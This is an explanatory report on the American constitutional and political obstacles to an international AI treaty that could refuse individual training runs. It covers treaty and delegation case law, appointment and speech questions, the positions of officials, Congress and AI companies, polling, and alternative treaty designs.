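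Justice Stephen Breyer and two colleagues dissented. They would have looked at a treaty's context more than its wording, and they feared that the decision cast doubt on about 70 other treaties. Law & Liberty's *Facilitating not Hindering American Compliance with International Law* similarly argues that binding international judgments should apply in American courts unless Congress legislates otherwise. This view has some support in the Constitution's text, which lists treaties among the supreme laws of the land. It would leave the company to persuade Congress to reject the refusal, whereas *Medellín* requires the treaty's supporters to persuade Congress first.

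The majority did accept that a treaty could give an international ruling force in American courts, "so long as the agreement is consistent with the Constitution". An AI treaty could therefore state that a refusal has the force of law in every member country. The Supreme Court has never decided how much effect the Constitution allows such a clause to have. Most lawyers also think that a treaty can't create a crime on its own, so Congress would have to enact any criminal penalties. Without a clear clause or a statute, the company wins at this point, and the United States breaks the treaty when the run starts.

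### Can Congress write the limits into law?

*Missouri v. Holland*, a case about migratory birds, suggests that Congress can pass a law to implement a treaty even if it would otherwise lack the power to pass that law. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if a treaty is valid, a statute that implements it is valid too, because the Constitution lets Congress pass laws "necessary and proper" to carry out federal powers.

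Opponents of that reasoning had their best chance to overturn it in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, put toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman got a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention.

All nine justices sided with Bond, but six of them avoided the constitutional question by finding that Congress had not clearly meant the statute to cover a local assault. Justice Antonin Scalia addressed that question, arguing that Congress may help the president make a treaty, for instance by paying the negotiators, but needs some other power to enforce one. *Congress's Limited Power to Enforce Treaties* (2015) argues that the Constitution's original meaning does not support his view. But it accepts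 that his concern is partly justified, because federal power could grow almost without limit if judges always deferred to Congress about what a treaty requires.

Scalia's theory would not help the Texas company much, because Congress can already regulate commercial training as interstate business. A professor who develops a better training method but sells nothing is a harder case. To restrict that research, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would require, the government might have to rely on *Holland*.

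### Can a later decision bind Americans?

Congress can copy a treaty's existing limits into a statute, but it will not have voted on an international body's later decision to refuse a company permission. The closest American precedent is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), which concerned the pesticide methyl bromide. The case was decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many of the cases against federal agencies.

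Methyl bromide damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, banned richer countries from producing or consuming it from 2005, except for uses that the member governments agreed were critical. This worked a little like prior approval:

1. American users applied to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for exemptions.
2. The United States asked the other governments to allow about 10,000 metric tons.
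3. In March 2004 the governments allowed 8,942 tons, of which 7,659 could come from new production and the rest had to come from existing stocks.
4. The EPA issued an American rule that put the exemption into effect.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because it thought the EPA had ignored conditions that the governments had attached, such as using available stocks before making more. The D.C. Circuit held that the governments' decisions were not law that a federal court could enforce. If they were, the judges wrote, Congress would have either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed people to amend a treaty without the president and the Senate. The judges gave the example of a Senate-approved treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, under which diplomats later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. They reasoned that nobody would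 think this agreement had changed the speed limit for American drivers.

According to Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), written a week after the ruling, commentators were already drawn to the passage about delegation. But the judges avoided settling the constitutional doubts they raised there by reading the treaty and the statute as creating a political commitment, and Judge Harry Edwards stressed in a concurring opinion how narrow the holding was. If a statute plainly made the agency's refusal binding, a court could not avoid the constitutional question that way.

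The Clean Air Act defines the Montreal Protocol to include later "adjustments", which the member governments can adopt without a new ratification. The parties in the methyl bromide case agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not have to rule on that definition. For methyl bromide, however, Congress told the EPA to follow the phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to be no stricter, so later tightening of the international schedule would not automatically tighten the American rule. A similar fixed-date clause in an AI statute would be safe in court, but Congress would have to vote each time the computing threshold fell.

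#### The nondelegation doctrine

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give away its power to legislate, but it can let others fill in details if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is easy to pass. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*.

In Federal Communications Commission (FCC) v. Consumers' Research, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) again declined to set a stricter limit on Congress's power to delegate. By six votes to three, it upheld a programme in which the FCC charges telecoms companies to subsidise service for poorer and rural customers. Congress had described the service as "evolving", and the majority thought that was sensible for a changing technology. A treaty's defenders could make the same argument for computing thresholds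 that fall as training methods improve.

The FCC also relies on a private company to estimate the programme's costs. The Supreme Court allowed this because the company's figures can't take effect without the commission's approval, "regardless of how freely given". The Court contrasted this with a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. It had struck that law down in 1936, partly because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the companies they regulated. A Chinese inspector could have a similar conflict because Beijing supports the Texas company's competitors, although the inspector would not be a private competitor. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a foreign official should count as a private party, an agency or something else for this purpose.

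Treaty supporters could point to Justice Brett Kavanaugh's concurring opinion in the FCC case, in which he argues that the doctrine matters even less in national security and foreign policy because the president has constitutional powers of his own in those areas. That is a weak argument for giving discretion to an agency the president doesn't control, though it is a good one for giving it to the president.

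Kavanaugh also noted that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to foreign policy. Eight months later, in the tariff case, Roberts rejected a foreign affairs exception. That part of his opinion lacked a majority, so the point is still open (reprinted in May and Myers 2026, *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement*). Congress could avoid the dispute by explicitly naming training runs and the agency's role in the statute.

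### Who may use federal power over a company?

The Constitution's Appointments Clause controls who can hold significant federal authority. The president nominates senior officers and the Senate confirms them. Congress can instead let the president alone, a department head or a court appoint "inferior" officers, who work under a supervisor. The officials of an international agency would not be appointed in any of these ways.

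The U.S. Supreme Court made this problem worse in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). On 29 June it ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overruling the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the majority's view that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". Refusing a licence under an American statute seems to fit that description.

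*Slaughter* concerned an American commissioner, so extending it to an international agency is an inference. But if the Constitution forbids a regulator whom the president appointed but can't fire, it is hard to see why it would allow one he can neither appoint nor fire. The majority left room for bodies with an unusual history, such as the Federal Reserve, but an AI agency would have no such history.

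Defenders would answer that the Appointments Clause doesn't apply to international officials, because they hold no American office and act for all the treaty's members under international law. The best precedent is a system of trade panels that the United States set up with Canada in 1988 and later extended to Mexico. The panels include foreign citizens, and their rulings on import duties bind American agencies. Opponents have challenged the panels in court, but judges dismissed the cases without deciding whether the panels were constitutional.

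Congress was concerned enough about the trade panels' constitutionality to write a fallback into the statute. If a court strikes down the panels' binding effect, the president may accept a panel's decision on behalf of the United States. The panels also have a narrower job than an AI agency would, since they review duties that an American agency has already set rather than deciding whether a company may go ahead with a project in Texas.

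### Which rights could the company claim?

A treaty can't remove an American company's constitutional rights. In *Reid v. Covert*, military courts had tried two women accused of killing their husbands, American servicemen stationed in Britain and Japan. The women had no civilian jury, and the military's authority to try them rested partly on agreements with those countries. The Supreme Court ruled the trials unconstitutional. Only four justices joined the passage placing the Constitution above treaties, but later courts have treated that principle as settled.

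Searches are the easiest problem to fix, because Congress can require warrants, as it did for chemical plants. Continuous monitoring by cameras and power meters is less familiar. The government can inspect closely regulated industries without a warrant, but by 2015 the Supreme Court had recognised only four: liquor, guns, mining and car junkyards.

The government must also pay for private property it takes. Refusing to allow one training run probably would not count as taking property, since the company keeps its chips and can use them to run its existing models. The company would have a much stronger claim if it had to hand over trade secrets or permanently disable its chips. But if it won, it would usually receive money rather than permission to train its model.

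Due process could cause more trouble. In 2012 President Obama ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farm projects near a navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that the company had been entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it before the order. The Texas company could demand at least as much. An international agency that refused a run because of another government's intelligence might be unable to explain its reasons. The company could also argue that an inspector who works for a rival power is biased.

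#### Is training a model a form of speech?

The company would probably claim that prior approval violates the First Amendment. The Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech in 2011, and an appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. If training counts as speech, the treaty's approval requirement resembles the old state laws that required a board to approve films before cinemas could show them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court allowed film licensing only if the board acted quickly, a judge could promptly review its decision, and the board had to prove its case.

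The government would reply that a training run is an industrial process. A limit based on the number of computing operations applies regardless of what the model will write, and courts are more lenient towards rules that don't depend on content. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law on similar reasoning in January 2025. For training itself, the government seems to have the better argument. No appeals court appears to have decided the question, and it is unsettled whether even a finished model's output counts as speech. In 2025, at an early stage of one case, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's answers as speech.

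Publishing research is much closer to ordinary speech than training a model is, so the institute's proposed ban on publishing some training methods would be at serious risk of being struck down. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. In 1979, a district judge did block a magazine article on hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. Releasing a model's weights falls between research and training, because the files carry information but also perform tasks when someone runs them.

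### What the scholars disagree about

Two law professors, Julian Ku and Curtis Bradley, raised constitutional objections to delegating federal power to international organisations. Ku argued in 2000 that such delegation weakens the structures that keep American government accountable. In 2003 Bradley proposed that courts should normally treat these organisations' decisions as non-self-executing, so that Congress or the president would have to act before those decisions changed American law.

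Edward Swaine replied in 2004 that the Constitution's structure exists largely to stop any one part of the government from gathering too much power. In his view, international delegation can serve the same purpose because it spreads power out. Oona Hathaway argues that a state exercises its sovereignty when it freely delegates, which leads to a similar conclusion. She also emphasises that states consent to these arrangements and usually keep a good deal of control over them.

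Swaine's argument suits a body with many members that writes general standards. It works less well for a treaty that gives a single rival, China, a veto over a particular American company, because such a veto transfers power more than it disperses it.

By 2013 the two sides were closer than this history suggests. Daugirdas (2013), in *Bradley Book Symposium*, reports that Bradley now found that the constitutional problems usually fade once one considers the relevant statutes, court decisions and historical practice. She cites the warrants for chemical inspections as an example of a problem solved. Ku, in Opinio Juris' *Bradley Book Symposium* (2013), thought that non-self-execution could handle most, but not all, delegations. The hard case that remains is when Congress deliberately gives a foreign decision direct effect.

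### If the refusal applies directly

Suppose Congress makes it illegal to start a large AI training run without the international agency's permission, and gives American officials no say in the decision. A company could argue that Congress has given federal power to people the president did not appoint and cannot fire.

The government's best answer is that Congress itself banned large runs and the agency only decides when to lift the ban. The Supreme Court accepted a somewhat similar argument in 1939, when it upheld a law that imposed federal inspection on a tobacco market only if two thirds of the growers voted for it. But the growers voted on whether to apply a rule Congress had written to their market, whereas the agency would judge each company's project separately. The present Court would probably side with the company, especially after *Slaughter*, though no decision directly covers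 the case.

Even if the company wins, it might not be allowed to do its training run. If the court strikes down only the agency's role, the ban remains and nobody has the power to lift it. If the court also strikes down the ban, every American developer can start training while the treaty still binds the United States. Congress could state in the statute which outcome it prefers, and courts usually respect such a choice.

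### If an American agency issues its own order

Suppose instead that the international agency sends its refusal to the Commerce Department. An official appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate reads the file, hears from the company and issues a US order that states the reasons for it. The company can challenge that order under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside agency decisions that are unlawful or badly reasoned.

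This version avoids most of the structural problems. The order rests on a statute, so *Medellín* no longer matters. The international agency only makes a recommendation, which the FCC case allows even if the department agrees nearly every time. An official whom the president can fire makes the final decision, and the company gets a hearing before a judge. The speech and property claims remain, but an American court can deal with them in the ordinary way. Congress would have to avoid requiring the department to copy every refusal, because that would return the real power to the international agency.

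The weakness for China is that the department might approve a run that the international agency had refused. A president could order the approval, and after *Slaughter* Congress probably can't protect an official who resists. The United States would then be breaking the treaty, even though the company had broken no American law. China would also want the same right to overrule a refusal, and it could use that right without a public record or review by an independent court.

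Congress could reduce the risk in two ways. It could require the department's approval before any large run, so that the chips would normally stay idle during a lawsuit. A judge who found a refusal badly reasoned would usually send it back to the department rather than approve the run. Congress could also give the decision to a commission and require a supermajority to approve any run that the international agency had refused. The Congressional Research Service lists supermajority voting among the options Congress still has after *Slaughter*. If approval took four of five votes, a president could fire the commissioners who voted no but would usually need the Senate to confirm their replacements.

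## Where American politics stands on international authority over AI

Even a treaty that American courts would uphold needs a president willing to negotiate it and enough senators willing to vote for it. As of late 2026, the president publicly opposes international control of AI. Some members of Congress want much stricter limits on AI than he does, but they want American officials to enforce them.

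### What the White House has rejected

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports.

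Kratsios gave his reasons in the rest of his statement, recorded in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, an automatic transcript of the debate. He argued that too much regulation stifles innovation and concentrates power, which makes tyrannical use of AI more likely. He listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress. He also wanted other countries to build their AI systems on American technology. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* connects this aim to a July 2025 executive order on AI exports, which was meant to spread American technology and standards around the world.

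Kratsios repeated the message at an AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). By the time he returned to the Security Council on 23 September, several governments and two leading AI companies were warning that humans could lose control of AI. He answered that such worries were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", as quoted in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

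Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). He compared people who fear AI with people who had warned about climate change, which he considers a hoax. He said he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution, but added that "we have to be careful" (Kovac 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*).

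These statements combine several objections, and a treaty's supporters would have to answer each one differently. Someone who doubts that AI is dangerous might change his mind after a disaster. Someone who wants the world to use American AI might accept a treaty that left American companies ahead. But someone who objects to international bodies on principle would still object after a disaster, and would probably prefer an American crackdown to a treaty.

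Trump's record suggests that principle only partly explains the opposition to international authority over AI. His speech opposed slowing AI down at all, which would rule out strict American limits as well as international ones. Yet in June 2026 his Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to switch off its two newest models within hours. His executive order that month asks developers for a month of early access to advanced models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). His administration seems comfortable with power over AI companies when Washington holds it and can decide case by case how hard to use it.

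The statements also leave more room for a deal with China than for a new UN agency. In 2025 Kratsios praised the "prudence and cooperation of statesmen" and called for "dealmaking and diplomacy". Trump spoke of joint guardrails after meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026. An agreement between two presidents would fit this outlook fairly well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft has only two initial council members, so a president could present it as such an agreement. But its Director-General and international inspectors closely resemble the centralised control that Kratsios rejected.

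Vice President J. D. Vance may matter more than Kratsios by the time a treaty is ready, because he could be the Republican candidate in 2028. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he complained that foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies and said America would not accept it. The United States then refused to sign the summit's non-binding declaration.

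### A voluntary accord with six companies

A week after his UN speech, Trump offered his alternative. On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on "Super Intelligence", the name he now prefers for all AI. They agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

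The accord has become somewhat more demanding since then. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House has also considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

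These terms don't let any official refuse a training run, and an auditor who finds a problem has no obvious way to stop the company. The accord could still help a future treaty a little. A country needs people who know how to audit frontier developers before it can promise other governments that its developers are obeying a limit, and six large companies are about to start paying for some of these auditors. The accord could also hurt a treaty's chances, because a senator who dislikes the treaty can say that the companies already have safety rules and nobody should replace them until they fail.

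### The governments that want an oversight body

On 21 September, the day before Trump's speech, a coalition of twenty countries including Germany and Canada called for a global body to oversee AI. The United States did not join them. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, notes that the call resembled a proposal by Anthropic.

Other officials made related requests that week. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted countries to prepare for "responsible pacing" of AI. British foreign secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards. France's foreign minister compared the situation to the start of the atomic age. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026), an opinion column, argues that Trump's wish to leave AI alone sets him apart even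 from Xi.

The United States is isolated, but fewer governments would agree to prior approval than its isolation suggests. Common standards leave enforcement to each country, and a body with "oversight" could do anything from writing reports to closing data centres. China is also less open to strict limits than its support for the UN suggests. In 2025 its representative wanted the UN to play the central role in AI governance and proposed a new organisation for AI cooperation. A year later its ambassador, Fu Cong, stressed that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and he promoted open-source models, whose weights no inspector can recall once a company has published them.

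The United States also loses little by staying out of an international AI body, because most of the companies that body would need to oversee are American. Axios (2025) made the opposite point after the first UN debate, that the United States might be left out of global agreements on handling AI disasters. That risk is a reason for Washington to join a system for reporting incidents, but a weak reason to let an international body decide what OpenAI may train.

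### Congress wants American enforcers

Few senators have said publicly how they would vote on a binding AI treaty, so the best evidence is the AI bills they have sponsored, which range from mild to extremely strict.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would require | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Testing before the release of very large models | Department of Energy |
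| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bipartisan group in the House | Disclosure, audits and incident reports | Developers and auditors, under federal rules |
| AI Emergency Button Act, September 2026 | John Kennedy (R) | A way to shut down any advanced model sold in the US | The developer |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | A permanent ban on superintelligence | A new Department of AI |

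The Sanders-Casar bill comes closest to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's goal. Its sponsors announced it on 23 September, the day of the Security Council session. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that it would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry. Reason magazine reported in November that it would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress.

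A ban that applied only in the United States would leave Chinese developers free to continue, so its supporters have a strong reason to want an agreement with China. The bill also helps with one stage of ratification, because it gives Congress a draft of the kind of statute a treaty would need. But under the bill, the official who stopped a company would answer to the American president, so a senator could support the whole bill and still refuse to let an international body make the same decision.

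Kennedy's much milder bill, which would require a shutdown switch but let the company decide when to use it, shows how hard it is to pass anything quickly. On 16 September he asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance it. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected that Congress didn't yet understand the technology well enough, and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that checks prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, which Kennedy rejected as another delay, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). One objection is enough to block such a request, so the episode is weak evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill.

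Hearings have dealt more with American competitiveness than with treaties. In September 2025, two weeks before his first Security Council speech, Kratsios testified to a subcommittee about the administration's plan for AI. *AI've Got a Plan* (2026) is the Senate Commerce Committee's official record of the hearing. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the full committee, used the hearing to promote a bill that would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. Cruz would probably vote against any international authority. In November 2024, he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether European governments and a British research group were improperly influencing American AI policy.

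Other senators support international cooperation with allies on technical standards. A 2024 bill from Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, would have had the United States form a coalition with like-minded governments to develop AI standards. The Commerce Committee approved it, but it never became law. Cooperation of this kind might win 67 votes, but it would not include China or give anyone the power to stop a training run.

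### Republicans who want limits on AI

The most interesting Republicans for a treaty's supporters are the populists, who distrust the AI companies and don't share Trump's enthusiasm for growth. Senator Hawley of Missouri is the clearest example. His bill with Blumenthal would forbid companies from releasing the largest models before they took part in a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. In 2023 the two senators proposed requiring developers of powerful models to have a licence. Hawley would be easy to persuade to vote for prior approval if the main obstacle were Republican dislike of regulation.

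His record on foreign policy suggests he would oppose such a treaty. In January 2025 he introduced a bill to cut American AI research off from China, including a ban on joint work with Chinese institutions. In August 2022 he cast the only vote against admitting Finland and Sweden to NATO, because he thought the United States should concentrate on China. A treaty that let Chinese inspectors into American data centres and told them what those data centres were doing would conflict with most of this record, though he might still accept it if he came to see superintelligence as a greater danger than China. He favours American licensing, but prior approval would also require him to accept international authority.

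Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, went further than Hawley in October 2025, when he signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported doing so. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. The statement is about thirty words long and doesn't specify who would enforce the ban. That probably helped such different people agree on it, but a treaty would have to specify who enforces it.

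Many populists also want to keep decisions about AI as local as possible. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. Senators had several reasons, including protecting children and the lack of any federal rules to replace the state ones. Still, Republicans who wouldn't let the federal government override the laws of states such as Tennessee seem unlikely to accept an international body's authority over US policy.

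At least three Republican senators have sponsored mandatory rules for advanced AI: Hawley, Kennedy and Jerry Moran of Kansas. Moran co-sponsored a 2024 bill to create a federal office that would review the riskiest models. A treaty backed by all three and every Democrat would still be eight votes short in the next Senate.

### What the companies have asked for

Executives often use the same words to support common standards and to support a body that can overrule a developer, so the two positions are easy to confuse. A standard might require every developer to test whether its model can help someone make a virus. A body with authority could read the test results and forbid the developer to continue.

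In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and two colleagues published a short essay on governing superintelligence. They thought the world would eventually need an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers released their models. They also suggested that governments or companies could agree to limit how much the most capable models improved each year. The same month, Altman told a Senate hearing that the United States should license the most powerful models.

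He later moved away from this. In a July 2024 newspaper article he called for a US-led coalition of democracies, though he still mentioned the nuclear agency as one possible model. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for American leadership. His requests to the Security Council in September 2026 would not let anyone overrule OpenAI. He asked for international standards, quick and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

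Altman also told the Council that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that "governments accountable to the people that they serve" should shape those decisions. Most sovereigntists would agree, but this principle is a much better argument for governing AI through American law than for giving authority to an official in an international agency.

**Anthropic** has moved in the opposite direction. In a January 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was unrealistic. By mid-September he and Altman were both calling on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Anthropic had made its own proposal for a global AI body. At the Security Council, Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for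 testing. Verification goes further than publishing standards because someone has to examine the models, but that inspector wouldn't necessarily have the power to stop the next model.

Both executives promised to slow down if they saw a threat. Both companies had also released new models in the week after they first called for pacing. A company can sincerely call for pacing and still release models, because if it stops alone it may lose customers to one that doesn't. That risk is a reason it might want a rule that covers everyone.

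Google has asked for less international authority over AI than Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has personally proposed. In early 2025 Hassabis suggested an international research centre for the most advanced AI and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to watch for unsafe projects. In its formal advice to the White House that March, Google instead asked the government to promote industry-led technical standards abroad and resist foreign rules that burden American companies. Where the two conflict, the formal advice is probably the better guide to how Google would lobby the Senate.

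Meta is the most wary of foreign rules. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its head of global affairs called the code an overreach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. But at the White House, Mark Zuckerberg praised the accord's layers of audits and controls and spoke about the need for public confidence.

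The European example is the closest the companies have come to accepting a foreign regulator. The EU can fine an American developer and order it to withdraw a model from the European market. But the developer can leave Europe and keep training in Texas, so the EU controls access to European customers but cannot stop the model from being built. The companies signed because they wanted those customers. Under a treaty requiring prior approval, they could not avoid regulation by leaving a market.

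#### The charge that incumbents want rules that suit them

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He thought the company was exaggerating the danger to win rules that would damage start-ups. Anthropic denied this. Other critics, including the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, have made similar charges against the leading developers generally.

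The charge is most plausible for licences and audits. If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue would hardly notice, but a start-up with $50 million might have to give up. Large companies can also afford to send experts to the meetings where officials write the standards. Rules that apply only above a high computing threshold reduce this problem, since almost no start-up can pay for a training run that large.

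Competitive advantage is a less plausible motive for supporting a halt. The institute's draft would protect the leading developers from newcomers, who could not train a better model than the ones already on sale. But OpenAI and Anthropic would lose most of their reason for spending so much on chips, and a company could find much cheaper ways to gain an advantage over its competitors. This may be why developers tend to ask only for standards, reporting and verification.

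Suspicion of the companies' motives matters in the Senate, whether or not it is justified. Industry support helped the chemical weapons treaty, but if Anthropic endorsed an AI treaty, some Republicans might take that as evidence against it.

### What the polls measure

Americans are much more open to international oversight of AI than their president is. In the most direct poll on the question, in early 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed more than 3,000 registered voters after they had read a short briefing and arguments on both sides. About three quarters wanted the United States to work towards an international agency that would set standards for large AI projects and inspect them. Around 70 percent of Republicans and more than 80 percent of Democrats supported the idea.

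Two polls from 2025 point in the same direction, though they asked about other things:

- **Gallup, spring 2025.** Eighty percent of about 3,100 adults preferred rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nearly nine in ten Democrats and about eight in ten Republicans agreed. Asked how the country should develop AI, about four in ten wanted to work with a broad group of allies and friendly countries, and only about one in seven wanted to go it alone.
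- **Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025.** Sixty-four percent of 2,000 adults thought that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it. The institute campaigns for such a ban, so it had an interest in the result.

Concern has probably grown since. The Express Tribune reported in September 2026 on a new poll in which most Americans saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity.

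The Maryland poll is good evidence that Republican voters don't reject an international AI agency as soon as they hear of one. But none of the three polls covered the hardest case, in which a Chinese inspector could stop an American company from training a model. That is much harder to support than an international agency that inspects large AI projects. The allies in Gallup's question don't include China. The Maryland poll also came more than two years before Trump called international control a globalist scheme, and voters often adopt the views of politicians they trust. In Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans who thought free trade agreements were good for the country fell from a majority in early 2015 to well under 40 percent by late 2016, after Trump had campaigned against them.

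### Why a majority of voters may not become 67 senators

The nuclear test ban treaty shows that public support does not guarantee ratification. In a June 1999 poll for groups that supported the treaty, about four in five Americans wanted the Senate to approve it. That October it got 48 votes, short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Even if the poll overstated support by 20 points, most Americans wanted the treaty approved.

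Senators care about how strongly people feel as well as how many agree. Imagine 100 voters in a Republican primary, of whom 60 mildly favour an AI treaty and 40 oppose it. Most will choose a candidate because of immigration or prices. If two of the supporters and ten of the opponents vote on the treaty alone, a senator who backs it has a net loss of eight votes, even though most of the voters agree with him. The disability convention failed in much this way, after homeschooling parents phoned their senators to oppose it and its many mild supporters didn't call.

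Ratification also depends on where public support is. Most of the Republican senators whose votes would decide ratification represent conservative states and worry more about losing a primary than a general election. Support for a treaty could grow in California, or rise by ten points nationally, without changing any of their minds.

Money could make the primary risk worse. By 2026, AI investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had put more than $100 million into a political organisation that opposes strict regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Most of this fight has been about American rules. A treaty that threatened to halt frontier training would give those investors and executives far more reason to spend, and it isn't clear that Anthropic would pay to defend a treaty that strict.

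Voters' tendency to follow their leaders could also help a treaty. If Trump or a Republican successor negotiated an agreement with China and presented it as the toughest deal anyone had ever made with the country, many Republican voters would probably support it, and senators worried about a primary challenge would have much less reason to oppose it.

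## Which treaty designs could pass

A treaty could limit AI without letting an international body approve or refuse individual training runs. Negotiators have at least five designs to choose from, ranging from a global agency with a veto to a standards body that can't compel anyone. One way to compare them is by who could refuse a Texas company's training run of just over 10²⁶ operations, which is large enough to count as frontier training under California law.

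### A global agency with a veto

Under the strictest design, an international agency can reject a company's application. The agency has no police, so the American government enforces the rejection by making the company leave its chips idle. The company can appeal only within the agency. If Congress let an American official reconsider the agency's decision, that decision would no longer be binding.

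The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft goes further and bans a run this large. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead in AI under their agreement, and opponents in the Senate would quote that admission. They propose such a strict ban because they think weaker pauses would not last. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. Developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped.

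### A US-China treaty with joint verification

The United States and China could instead agree on the same cap. Each government would enforce it on its own companies and check the other's. The most detailed version is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, published in July 2026. Vice President Vance read the group's previous scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In Plan A, the two governments make a deal in 2029, pause development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. The group's *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. The group puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its researchers.

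Plan A has no global regulator. Under a treaty like this, an American agency would refuse to let a Texas company do a training run that exceeded a cap in an American statute, and the company could sue. Chinese inspectors could check what the chips were doing and report a violation to Beijing, but they couldn't approve or refuse anything. If the American agency let the run go ahead anyway, China's main remedy would be to stop complying as well.

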